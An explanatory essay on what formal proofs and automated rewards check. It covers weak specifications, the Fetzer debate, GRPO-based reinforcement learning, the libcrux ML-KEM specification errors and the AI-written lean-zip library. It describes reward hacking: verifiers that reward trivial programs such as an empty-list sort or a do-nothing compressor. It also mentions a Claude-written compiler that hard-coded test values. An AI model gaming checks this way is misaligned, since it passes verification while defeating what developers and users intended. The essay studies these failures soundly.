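# Do formal proofs and automatic rewards check what people actually meant?

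## What a proof or a test checks, and how the result becomes a reward

Formal verification means proving, in logic that a computer can check, that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. Engineers use it for software where a bug would do serious damage, such as operating system kernels and cryptographic libraries, and mathematicians use the same tools to check theorems. Testing is older and far more common. Someone picks some inputs, runs the program and compares the outputs with the right answers. Both methods produce a pass or fail result that a machine computes without human judgement. These results are easy to produce in bulk, and AI developers now use them as rewards to train language models.

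A pass shows that the program agrees with the specification or the tests. No step of the proof checks whether the specification agrees with the intent, which is what the people concerned actually want. They mostly express this in ordinary language or never put it into words.

### From intent to verdict

A request can fail to say what someone meant, even before anyone writes a test or a proof. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1,2,3,2,4], one reader returns [1,2,3,4], keeping one copy of each number. Another returns [1,3,4], removing the 2 entirely because it occurs twice. Both results fit the request. A language model will typically write the version that keeps one copy, so a user who meant the other gets code that looks fine but doesn't do what they wanted.

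Next, a person or a program translates the description into a formal specification, in a language with exact rules. Many errors enter at this step, even on small problems. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a collection of 161 short programming exercises with formal specifications written by hand in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The audit found arguably erroneous specifications in 80 exercises, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. In 13 more exercises, the English text allowed a defensible reading other than the one in the formal version, so the problem was in the description. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion piece in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, puts errors in specifications at least as high as errors in programs.

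Once the specification is written, a verifier checks the program against it. A verifier here is any program that accepts or rejects an answer, a proof or a piece of code. The verifier may have a bug, the proof may rest on an unproved assumption, and a test suite may miss an input that breaks the program. When the program passes, somebody installs it on a physical machine, or a training run turns the pass into a reward for a model.

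In a letter in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), Joshua Turner pointed out that a verifier can show only that one encoding does the same thing as another, never that either does what the people who asked for the system intended. That limit is still the central difficulty, though Turner was wrong to conclude that automatic verifiers would end up as historical curiosities.

### How a proof assistant works

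A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is software for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check. The user writes a statement, for instance that a certain function returns an ordered list for every input. Then the user, an automatic search procedure or an AI model produces a proof. Lean turns the proof into a proof term, a single, often enormous expression that records each inference down to the basic rules of the logic. A small program called the kernel goes through the term, works out what it proves, and accepts the proof if that matches the statement.

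Nobody has to trust whatever found a proof, because a small, independent checker examines the proof itself. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a proof term to a cryptographic certificate, which an untrusted party may produce by any method. ammkrn's *Trust*, a guide to Lean's checker, applies this to tactics, the helper programs that fill in routine steps. However complicated a tactic is, it must produce a term that the checker accepts. The same reasoning applies to a proof that an AI system writes and no human reads.

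That leaves the trusted base, which is everything a proof relies on without proving it. Part of it is easy to inspect. In Lean, a user can postpone a proof with the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean turns into an axiom (a statement accepted without proof). A one-line command lists all the axioms behind a theorem. The Lean manual names three as standard and harmless, and any other is worth checking.

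The manual also distinguishes honest proofs from possibly malicious ones, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. For that group it recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the statement in a separate, trusted file, and the tool checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, with every underlying definition unchanged. It also runs the proof through several independently written kernels. The manual lists what users must still trust after these checks, including that the person wrote the statement correctly. Lean can establish that somebody has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

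Trusting a theorem about a program's text requires trusting little beyond Lean's kernel. According to ammkrn, anyone who expects the theorem to hold for the compiled program also trusts Lean's compiler, the C compiler behind it, the operating system and the hardware.

### Every input, or a few inputs for real

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, write the contrast between proof and test in symbols. Let $R$ be the set of pairs $(x, y)$ such that $y$ is an acceptable output for the input $x$, and let $\mathrm{dom}(R)$ be the set of valid inputs. A program $p$ is correct if

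$$\forall x \in \mathrm{dom}(R):\ (x, p(x)) \in R.$$

Ideally, $R$ would be the intended relation, $R_I$, but nobody has a complete statement of it. A test suite samples $R_I$ with a finite list of inputs and their acceptable outputs. If $p$ gets all of them right, it passes, which is partial evidence that it satisfies $R_I$. A proof establishes the whole formula for every valid input, but with $R_F$, the relation that the formal specification defines, which may differ from $R_I$.

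The gaps between tested inputs matter more for software than for most machines. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, observes that an experienced driver can judge a car from a short drive, but compares a program to a car that drives beautifully and might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Another of the 1979 letters compares programmers who only test to geometers before Euclid, who could only check a theorem by trying it on some diagrams.

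A test, by contrast, runs the compiled program on a real machine, so a crash, a garbled character or a ten-minute wait will show up even if nobody thought to rule it out.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of natural numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. In Lean, this requirement, a program and a proof that the program meets it fit in a few lines.

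```
inductive Ascending : List Nat → Prop
  | nil : Ascending []
  | one (x : Nat) : Ascending [x]
  | cons (x y : Nat) (rest : List Nat) :
      x ≤ y → Ascending (y :: rest) → Ascending (x :: y :: rest)

def f (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem f_ascending : ∀ l, Ascending (f l) := fun _ => Ascending.nil
```

The opening lines define "ascending", following *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online program-proof textbook *Software Foundations*. An empty list is ascending, and so is a list with one element. A longer list is ascending if its first two elements are in order and the list from the second element onwards is ascending. The program `f` ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem states that the output of `f` is ascending for every list `l`, and its proof applies the rule about empty lists in a single step. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because the theorem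 is true.

An ordinary test would have exposed `f`, because its output for [3,1,2] is not [1,2,3]. Such a test can detect a mistake in the specification because whoever works out the expected output by hand works it out from the intent. Richard Hill, another of the 1979 letter-writers, held that neither testing nor proof can detect such a mistake, since the program does meet its specification. His claim is too broad, but he has a point about tests derived from the formal specification. If a tester feeds `f` a million random lists and checks only whether each output is ascending, `f` will pass every time.

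The missing clause is that the output must contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Without the requirement on counts, a program could return [1,2] for [2,1,2]. The textbook's full condition is that for every list the output is ascending and is a permutation (a rearrangement) of the input. Sullivan, in the notes for a Lean course, proves that insertion sort meets this condition. A list of natural numbers has exactly one ascending arrangement, so any two programs that meet the full specification return the same output for every such list.

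Programs that satisfy both clauses need not be equally useful. Software Foundations states that the chapter proves nothing about efficiency. A program that goes through the arrangements of a list one by one until it finds an ascending one satisfies both clauses, but a list of 20 different numbers has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ arrangements, and at a billion per second a full search would take 77 years. The theorem doesn't cover memory use either. If the list holds records instead of numbers, such as invoices to sort by date, the output is no longer unique, because two invoices with the same date may come out in either order, and the user may care which. The theorem also concerns mathematical natural numbers, which have no upper limit. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) recalls that informal correctness proofs of binary search assumed such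 numbers too, although in many languages a large enough sum overflows the machine's integers.

The empty-list trick also works on a specification that expert reviewers labelled "strong". The language model GPT-4 wrote it for a program that finds the elements two arrays have in common. It requires that everything in the result occur in both arrays and that the result contain no repeats. Lahiri reports that an automated check found the empty list satisfies both conditions.

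Nobody can prove that a specification has all the clauses it needs. The textbook quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." The textbook also advises stating the specification in two different ways and proving that the two agree. That catches writing mistakes, but it would not have caught the missing clause, because "each element is at most the next" and "every earlier element is at most every later one" agree, and the empty list satisfies both.

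### Four faults and what they do to the verdict

"Ascending order" on its own is a weak specification because wrong behaviour can satisfy it as well as the intended behaviour. Specifications can have other faults too. Depending on the fault, the verifier may pass something that misses the intent (a false acceptance) or fail something that meets it (a false rejection). The table uses the example of a user who wants an ordinary ascending sort.

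| Fault | A sorting specification with this fault | Wrong programs that pass | Right programs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The output is the input in descending order | Descending sorts | All |
| Weak | The output is in ascending order | The program that returns an empty list, and many more | None |
| Vacuous | For every list with fewer than zero elements, the output is a correct sort | All | None |
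| Too strict | The output is the input rearranged so that each element is greater than the one before | None | All, since [2,2] has no such arrangement |

A wrong specification accepts incorrect programs and rejects correct ones. The cryptographic library libcrux had this fault because its formal specification computed the wrong function.

Vacuous statements are the extreme case of weak ones. They are trivially true, often because their assumptions contradict each other. The Lean manual warns that anyone who assumes a false statement can prove any statement. Contradictory assumptions are hard to notice in a long formal text, because the only symptom is that everything verifies. Vacuity can also affect how specifications are scored. CLEVER credits a model's specification if the model can prove it equivalent to the reference. Any two specifications that no program could satisfy are equivalent,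 and Sosso and colleagues point out that the scoring method accepts such pairs.

A stricter assumption about the input can let errors through, because the proof then covers fewer inputs. Agarwal and colleagues use the task of finding the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array, and one of their deliberately faulty specifications assumes that every element is strictly greater than the last. Each number then occurs only once, so a binary search that stops at any match always finds the leftmost one, and the program verifies. But if the program searches for 20 in [10,20,20,20,30], it looks in the middle first and returns position 2, counting from zero, when the right answer is 1. Another of their specifications omits the assumption that the array is sorted. No one can then verify a correct binary search, because it may miss a number that is in an unsorted array.

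(Researchers also speak of "sound" and "complete" specifications, but not consistently. For Lahiri a sound specification rejects no valid program; for Agarwal and colleagues it accepts no wrong result.)

### Fetzer's objection

An older dispute was about the link between the program and the machine, rather than the link between intent and specification discussed so far. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in Communications of the ACM that program verification cannot, even in principle, guarantee how a program will perform. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, gives a fair account of the argument. An algorithm is an abstract object, so people can prove things about it with mathematical certainty. A program running on a computer is part of a physical system, and what people know about how physical systems behave comes from experience and is therefore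 uncertain.

Ten verification researchers, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues (1989), called Fetzer's article ill-informed and dangerous in *Editorial Process Verification*. They wrote that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee and that Fetzer had attacked a straw man. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two founders of the field, had made that promise in their writings. Hoare had indeed written that people can in principle find out all the consequences of executing a program from its text, by deduction alone. But the mathematician Richard Dudley noticed that Barwise's version of the quotation left out the phrase "in any given environment", which Hoare had used to describe executing the program. Barwise replied that "environment" might mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Fetzer is right if it means the physical surroundings,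 but if it means the model, the proof is possible and is as useful as the model is accurate.

The reply that has lasted is that a proof is relative to stated assumptions and useful on those terms, like the rest of applied mathematics. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, lists what can still go wrong. The machine may break, its manual may misdescribe it, the compiler or the proof checker may contain errors, and the specification may not describe what the customer wanted. McCarthy was not much worried about hardware faults, remarking that everyone would be far better off if they were the usual reason programs fail.

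McCarthy also distinguished two kinds of specification for programs that act on the world. One covers only the program's inputs and outputs, such as a rule that a landing-control program clears an aeroplane only after the one ahead has left the runway. A mathematician can check this from the program text. The other covers results in the world, such as aeroplanes landing safely, which also depend on sensors, radios and pilots who follow instructions. Smith, in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), describes a newly installed warning system that mistook radar reflections from the rising moon for a Soviet attack. Its designers had not considered the moon, so a proof that the program met its specification would not have accounted for it either.

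By 1990 the parties agreed more than their tone suggested. Fetzer (1990), in *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, held that formal proofs give relative, inconclusive evidence about performance and should be one method among several. Charlie Martin, until then an opponent in that exchange, disagreed with "effectively none of it". A few people never accepted the word "impossible". Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a five-line refutation. If the specification is logically equivalent to TRUE, any program, together with its hardware, has a one-step proof. This works only because the specification is vacuous, so it doesn't help anyone who wanted a useful guarantee.

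In practice, developers use proof and testing together. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof of its functions, still test it. One of them, Gerwin Klein, told Paulson that they test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations that it does not cover, and speed. They also test verified code to confirm that the interface is what they intended.

### From verdict to reward

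Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes the verdict itself as a training signal. A language model receives a problem and samples several answers, which differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. A verifier scores each answer 1 or 0. It may run unit tests or compare a multiple-choice answer with the key, to take the examples in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), or it may be the kernel of a proof assistant. Training then adjusts the model so that accepted answers become more likely and rejected ones less. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for this, the push on an answer depends on how it did compared with its group, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) sets out:

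$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \epsilon}$$

$r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers, std is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two answers out of eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer gets a push of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

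Suppose the verifier uses the weak sorting specification. Seven of the eight answers are real sorting programs whose proofs contain a mistake, since proving that a real sorting program works takes some effort. The eighth returns an empty list and has a valid one-step proof. Only that answer scores 1, so its push is about +2.6, larger than before. *Checking the Checkers* notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false acceptances. Raising the reward in ways that do not serve the intent behind it is usually called reward hacking. The model does not need to be cunning, because the trick only has to turn up once among the sampled answers. False rejections also do damage, because the correct answer scores 0 and, if any other answer in the group passes, training makes the correct one less likely.

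## libcrux: a formal specification that computed the wrong function

Cryspen, a Paris company that specialises in formal verification, develops libcrux, an open-source cryptography library in the programming language Rust. It includes an implementation of ML-KEM, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key over a public network. ML-KEM is designed to withstand large quantum computers, which could break most of the public-key encryption now in use. NIST, the US standards agency, published ML-KEM as the standard FIPS 203. Bhargavan, Kiefer and Tamvada presented Cryspen's version as fast and formally verified in *Verified ML-KEM (Kyber) in Rust* (2024). They also reported that it had helped uncover a timing bug in other implementations, which would have let an attacker recover private keys.

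Cryspen's formal specification of ML-KEM departed from FIPS 203 in two places, and both errors stayed in the file for eighteen months before an outside critic published them. ML-KEM should be one of the easier things to specify correctly, because NIST defines it in public formulas and pseudocode.

### What Cryspen set out to prove

Barbosa, Bhargavan and colleagues point out in *Formal Specifications for Certifiable Cryptography* that standards like FIPS 203 use semi-formal English, which often doesn't suit program verification. So Cryspen rewrote FIPS 203 in F*, a proof assistant that sends most routine reasoning to an automatic solver called Z3. The resulting specification is a set of short mathematical functions that mirror the operations in the standard.

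The Rust code must also be translated into F*. Cryspen does this with a tool described in *hax* (Bhargavan, Buyse and colleagues). The tool turns each Rust function into an F* function, and the developers then attach a contract to it (Oliveira, Hülsing and colleagues, 2025, *Real-World Verification of Software for Cryptographic Applications*). A typical contract is that the function returns the same result as the matching function in the specification. *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, 2024) sets two goals for the ML-KEM code, that it never panics (Rust's word for aborting with an error) and that it is functionally correct.

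"Verified against a specification in F*" therefore means F* has confirmed that, for every valid input, the translated Rust function agrees with a function somebody wrote after reading FIPS 203. The proof does not check that person's function against the standard.

### The wrong constant

ML-KEM calculates with whole numbers from 0 to 3328, wrapping round at 3329 like the hours on a clock. To keep messages short, the sender compresses each number to $d$ bits, and the receiver decompresses it to something close to the original. With 4 bits, for instance, all the numbers from 105 to 312 compress to 1. Decompressing 1 should return the middle of that range, 208. The correct rule is

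$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329x + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Adding half the divisor first turns this into rounding to the nearest whole number. The specification had

$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329x + 1664}{2^d} \right\rfloor$$

The number 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down. It is the right constant for compression, which divides by 3329 and appears directly above in the same file. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* made the error public on February 12, 2026, and traces it to the first version of the file, from August 2024. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, wrote that version.

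For $d=4$ and $x=1$, the specification gives 4993/16, which rounds down to 312, while the standard gives 3337/16, which rounds down to 208. For $d=1$ and $x=0$, the specification gives 1664/2 = 832, while the standard gives 0.

| Bits ($d$) | Input ($x$) | FIPS 203 | Cryspen's specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1665 | 2496 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
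| 11 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Symbolic Software states that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of $d$ that ML-KEM uses: 1, 4, 5, 10 and 11. This is true for the first four but not for 11, which only the largest version, ML-KEM-1024, uses. At 11, the two constants are 1664 and 1024, and the divisor is 2048. The difference of 640 between the constants changes the result only if the remainder of the correct division is at least 1408. Because 3329 is odd, each remainder from 0 to 2047 occurs exactly once as $x$ runs through its 2048 values, so the formulas agree on 1408 inputs and differ by one on the other 640. The specification is still wrong, but someone testing it by hand at 11 bits, starting from zero, would have seen two correct answers before the first wrong one.

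The wrong formula also passes the natural sanity check of proving that compression undoes decompression. Some algebra shows that it always returns the largest number that compresses to $x$, where the standard returns the one in the middle, so compressing the result still gives $x$ back.

The one-bit case matters most because it carries the message. ML-KEM turns each message bit into a number, 0 for a zero and 1665 for a one, and adds random noise to hide it. The receiver reads anything within 832 of zero as a zero and everything else as a one. Under the specification, a zero becomes 832 and a one becomes 2496. These are the last numbers the receiver reads correctly, so any upward noise flips the bit. A program that followed the specification would garble nearly every 256-bit message, and a test that encrypted and then decrypted a message would reveal the error.

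The Rust code did not follow the specification. Its formula arranges the shifts and additions differently, but gives the same result as the correct rule.

### A missing transform and an impossible lemma

The second error is in encryption. ML-KEM works on polynomials with 256 coefficients, and multiplying them directly is slow. Implementations first convert them with the number-theoretic transform (NTT), multiply them in the transformed form, where it is cheap, and convert back. FIPS 203 has the sender compute one part of the ciphertext as

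$$v = \mathrm{NTT}^{-1}(\hat{t}^{\,T} \circ \hat{y}) + e_2 + \mu$$

The term in brackets is the transformed product. The noise $e_2$ and the message $\mu$ are not in transformed form. Cryspen's specification left out $\mathrm{NTT}^{-1}$, which converts the product back, and added the three terms directly.

In a toy version with two coefficients, let the transform take the pair $(a, b)$ to $(a+b, a-b)$, so that (3, 2) becomes (5, 1). Adding the noise (1, 0) to the ordinary form gives (4, 2). Adding it to the transformed form gives (6, 1), which is neither (4, 2) nor its transform, (6, 2).

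The specification handles both the other part of the ciphertext and the decryption correctly. The Rust function for $v$ has an English comment with the right formula, and its code implements that formula, but the formal contract attached to the function repeats the mistake. Someone could have spotted it by comparing the contract with the comment a few lines away.

The third error was in a proof, not in the specification. One function unpacks 24 bytes into sixteen 12-bit numbers, each between 0 and 4095. A lemma about it, added in a change described as "remove admit", claimed that each number fits in one bit, so is 0 or 1. Symbolic Software attributes the error to somebody copying the lemma for the one-bit version and forgetting to change a 1 to a 12. The main theorem about the function relies on this lemma but has the correct bound, and the step between them is valid because any number that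 fits in one bit also fits in twelve. Only the lemma is false, and F* would have rejected it if anyone had used it to check the lemma.

### Why the build reported no errors

Admitting a claim in F* means accepting it without proof, much like using `sorry` in Lean. Developers routinely do this when a proof is unfinished or a check is slow. Cryspen's build files listed whole modules to admit, including the one containing ML-KEM's encryption, which was supposed to connect the Rust code to the specification. The function with the missing transform was also labeled "lax", which makes F* skip the proof of the function's contract.

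The false lemma got through for a different reason. By default, a build setting put slow modules on the admitted list, and the unpacking module counted as slow. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no script or automatic check that turned the setting off. In lax mode, the tactic meant to prove the lemma marked every goal as done.

Meanwhile Cryspen's status table had "yes" for the correctness of both modules, although the unpacking file's header gave its status as "Lax". The package description for version 0.0.3 of Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024) also listed serialization (packing and unpacking) and the high-level algorithms as formally verified. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, wrote that all the code must be reverified before Cryspen merges any change. If Symbolic Software has read the build files correctly, that reverification skipped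 the relevant modules.

A partisan blog post, flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, says that 58.4% of deployed ML-KEM code has checked proofs, and that the build accepts without proof all the code specific to ARM chips, which most phones use. Cryspen had been open about the ARM code, since its package description listed only the portable code and the code for Intel's AVX2 instructions as verified.

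### A proof compares two descriptions

If Cryspen had run the missing proofs, F* would have had to prove that correct Rust code matched an incorrect specification. That claim is false, so the proof would have failed unless there was a contradiction elsewhere in the assumptions. The failure alone would not have shown whether the code or the specification was wrong. Z3 also fails to prove some true claims, so the developers might have blamed the solver first. But sooner or later somebody would have compared the two formulas.

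If a programmer had instead written the Rust code from the F* specification and copied the 1664, the proof would have succeeded and the library would have contained verified code that garbles messages.

A proof checks that two descriptions are consistent, so it can expose an error only if the descriptions don't share it. It therefore helps to have different people write them, or to write them from different sources. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the same arrangement for the company's own library. The formal specification comes from the standard, a model comes from the Rust code, and the proof compares the two.

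In Apple's case, by contrast, the specification was right, the code was wrong, and Apple ran the proof. According to Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026), Apple checked its code against the official standards and found a step missing from an early version of ML-DSA, a companion standard for digital signatures. In rare cases the omission could have produced wrong output, and ordinary testing would probably have missed it. Apple fixed the code before releasing it.

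Bhargavan's previous team at the French research institute Inria built HACL*, an older cryptographic library, with Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. Its code runs in Firefox and Linux. Over nine years of use, Bhargavan reports two bugs in the specifications behind its 245,000 lines of verified F*. Both times the team "had to change the code and proofs", which suggests that the verified code had matched a wrong specification. Two in nine years is a good record, though it counts only the errors that people found. Other bugs turned up more often in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany 135,000 lines generated from the F* code. On that evidence, verification kept mistakes out of the code it covered.

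Running every proof would not have exposed a fourth error. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs' libcrux* (2026) reports that it is in the ML-DSA part of the library, in the definitions that describe Intel's vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. A function that should multiply $x$ by $y$ multiplies $x$ by itself, so 3 times 5 comes out as 9. Cryspen had hidden this definition from Z3 and supplied some facts about the function as axioms, such as that multiplying by zero gives zero. The definition contradicts that axiom because it makes 3 times 0 equal to 9, but Z3 uses only the axioms, so it cannot detect the contradiction.

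Symbolic Software's own account supports a weaker claim than its conclusion that Z3 would accept incorrect code. The axioms describe ordinary multiplication, which is also what the chip does, so a proof that uses only the axioms should still reach true conclusions. The danger is that a later proof might also use the definition and so work from contradictory premises.

The translation from Rust is another reason a proof can pass on bad code, because F* checks the translated model and not the Rust program. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* tests this with small programs written for the purpose. One prepares a secret key for Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, and must clear a certain bit. It sets the bit instead, and the next line tells F* to assume the bit is clear. F* still reported that it had verified everything. Another program exploits overflow, which makes Rust test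 builds stop with an error but release builds silently wrap round. hax models only the first behaviour. These programs show that the tool can miss such faults, but not that libcrux contains them. Symbolic Software also confirmed by experiment that the checks work for simple arithmetic and loops of fixed length.

### Thirteen faults, and who counted them

In *Verification Theatre* (2026), Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who runs Symbolic Software, lists thirteen faults in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. The four described above were in specifications and proofs, and the other nine were in code that nobody had verified. One of those nine, an inconsistency in byte order between versions of the code for different chips, made decryption fail for users of the messaging app Signal.

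Another of the nine was in the code that checks ML-DSA signatures. The standard requires every number in one part of a signature to stay below a limit, which is 130,994 for the smallest version. The code doubled one constant, so it tested against 262,066 instead. The signature format cannot hold a number above 131,072, so the test could never fail. A dishonest signer could have produced signatures that libcrux accepted and other programs rejected. Cryspen corrected this on March 4, 2026, along with a second fault in the same procedure. Symbolic Software's update from that week does not mention a correction to the multiplication definition.

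Bugs in verified projects are often in the code around the proved part, as they were in the compression library lean-zip. Kobeissi objects to how Cryspen described the boundary between proved and unproved code, and the paper calls a gap between what a project claims to have verified and what it has verified "verification theatre". For comparison, the paper examines the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and finds the same types of failure, but AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes its proofs as covering "portions of" the library. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of the paper, adds that AWS reruns its proofs automatically on every change and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platform.

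The summary also describes Kobeissi's method for auditing such a library, which needs only a text editor and command-line search. The auditor first looks for modules that the build admits without proof, then compares the specification with the published standard, especially its constants, bounds and transforms. Next, the auditor checks whether the solver receives the proof obligations and whether the public claims match the build settings. Comparing the specification with the standard would reveal the wrong constant, but someone has to do this by reading, since no proof covers it.

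Kobeissi has a commercial interest in the outcome because Symbolic Software sells security audits and, in May 2026, released a competitor to hpke-rs. His findings include file names, line numbers and dates, so readers can check them, and the arithmetic of the decompression error is correct except in the 11-bit case. His claims about consequences, such as those about the multiplication axioms, need more care.

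Cryspen's reply, a post by Bhargavan, came before most of this, on the same day as Symbolic Software's report on the specification. Bhargavan argues that verification removes whole classes of bugs from the modules it covers, but that the other modules, the compilers and the tools still need review and testing. Bhargavan also writes that not all of libcrux has proofs, and that the library is a pre-release that users should discuss with its developers before adopting. The post lists two recent bugs, both outside the verified parts. Bhargavan introduced one of them, in fallback code for ARM chips that lack a certain instruction. It corrupted hash values and produced wrong shared secrets, according to GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025).

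Bhargavan also wrote that no bugs had been found "in the verified code". The specification errors do not contradict this for the programs people run, because the Rust functions concerned were correct. bshastry also compared libcrux with two other ML-KEM implementations on automatically generated inputs and found no wrong result in 77.7 million comparisons, though these reached only about 60% of the lines in libcrux's ML-KEM files. The statement is still misleading, because Cryspen's status table counted some modules as verified when the build had never checked their proofs. The programmers and testers deserve the credit for the absence of bugs in those modules.

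Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and merged the same fixes a few days later. Cryspen had filed public advisories for the faults by late March, according to flyingpenguin, which also quotes Bhargavan as admitting that "we did not do great with these advisories". VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* lists several of the repairs, all to running code. In June, Cryspen moved its cryptographic work to a new company (*Announcing CE Labs*, 2026), so later texts call libcrux a CE Labs product. Cryspen has since renamed itself pereq and released a version of hax that can produce Lean, using a translator called Aeneas. Symbolic Software had named Aeneas's approach as the way to close two of the gaps it found in hax.

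### What this specification would reward

As far as the published record shows, nobody has trained a model on libcrux's specification. If a developer rewarded a model for writing decompression functions that F* proves match it, functions that follow FIPS 203 would fail. If one sampled function copied the constant 1664 from the specification, it alone would score 1 and training would favour it, as with the empty-list program in the sorting example. The model would then learn to write the version that garbles messages.

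With the module admitted, as in Cryspen's default build, every function with the right types would score 1, so the model would learn nothing from the problem while the developer saw a perfect pass rate. Requiring both the proof and an encrypt-then-decrypt test would be better. No function could satisfy both, and a problem that is never solved would give the developer a reason to read the specification again.

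## lean-zip: a proved compression library under 105 million test runs

In libcrux, Cryspen's build skipped the proofs that could have exposed the specification errors. Lean's kernel has accepted the main theorem of lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean, so the open question is how much that theorem covers. AI agents wrote the library and its proofs in early 2026 as a Lean version of zlib, a widely used C library that compresses data and later restores it exactly. zlib uses the DEFLATE compression method, as do gzip and most ZIP files.

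### How the agents built it

Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit that develops Lean, ran the project as an experiment. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, described it in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). The agents ran Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, without special training in theorem proving and with little human guidance. They wrote a readable Lean implementation, ran zlib's existing test suite on it, and then stated and proved some of its properties. They had also begun a faster version, which they intended to prove equivalent to the readable one. CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, counts about 660 AI sessions and 653 merged changes between February 19 and April 22. The main theorem was ready by February 28, when de Moura published it. In slightly simplified notation, it states:

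```
theorem zlib_round_trip (input : ByteArray) (lvl : UInt8)
    (small : input.size < 2^30) :
    ZlibDecode.decompressSingle (ZlibEncode.compress input lvl) = .ok input
```

In words, if you compress any data smaller than 1 GiB ($2^{30}$ bytes, or about a billion) at any compression level and then decompress the result, the decompressor reports success (`.ok`) and returns exactly the original.

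The size limit comes from the proof, not from compression itself. De Moura explains that the agents gave the decompressor "fuel", a counter that limits how many steps it may take, and picked a bound large enough to finish the proof. In a later version, shown in slides on Lean's website, the caller chooses the maximum output size, and the theorem holds for any data within it. This limit also helps against zip bombs, small files that expand until they exhaust the computer's memory. CC prints a similar theorem with a caller-chosen limit, but still describes it as covering "every input under 1 GiB", a figure that no longer appears in the formal statement.

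### What else satisfies the theorem

A library that does no compression satisfies the theorem too:

```
def compress (data : ByteArray) (_ : UInt8) : ByteArray := data
def decompressSingle (c : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok c

theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (_ : data.size < 2^30) :
    decompressSingle (compress data level) = .ok data := rfl
```

Both functions return what they receive. The proof, `rfl`, works because the two sides are equal by definition. De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", contrasting proofs with the tests for a C compiler, also written by Claude, that hard-codes values to pass them. The theorem holds for every input, but whoever writes the functions can choose ones that make it easy to prove. A model rewarded for any pair of functions with this property would learn to write functions that do nothing, as with the empty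 list in the sorting example. Morrison's agents were instead asked to rewrite zlib, and they had to pass zlib's tests first.

Adding the clause "the output is shorter than the input" doesn't work, because no lossless compressor can satisfy it for every input. There are $256^n$ different files of $n$ bytes but only $(256^n - 1)/255$ shorter ones, and a decompressor can't restore two different inputs from the same output. So at most about one file in 255 can get shorter. Compressors are useful because the files people actually have are among the ones that shrink, but nobody has a formal definition of those files. DEFLATE also has a mode for storing data uncompressed, so a compressor could follow the format and save no space.

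The theorem also allows a format that no other program can read. A compressor that flips every bit satisfies it, provided the decompressor flips them back. A mistake could have the same effect. DEFLATE replaces a repeated passage with a code for its length, and code 257 stands for three bytes. If the agents had misread this as four in both the compressor and the decompressor, lean-zip would still restore its own files, but gzip would garble or reject them. De Moura argues that testing finds nothing when the tests and the code share a wrong assumption, and that proving exposes such assumptions. A round-trip theorem doesn't expose them when the same agents write both the compressor and the decompressor.

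The theorem also doesn't cover files that lean-zip's compressor couldn't have produced. DEFLATE allows many ways to compress the same data, which is why other compressors, such as Google's Zopfli, exist (Senjak, 2018). Most files that people decompress come from other software, and some come from attackers.

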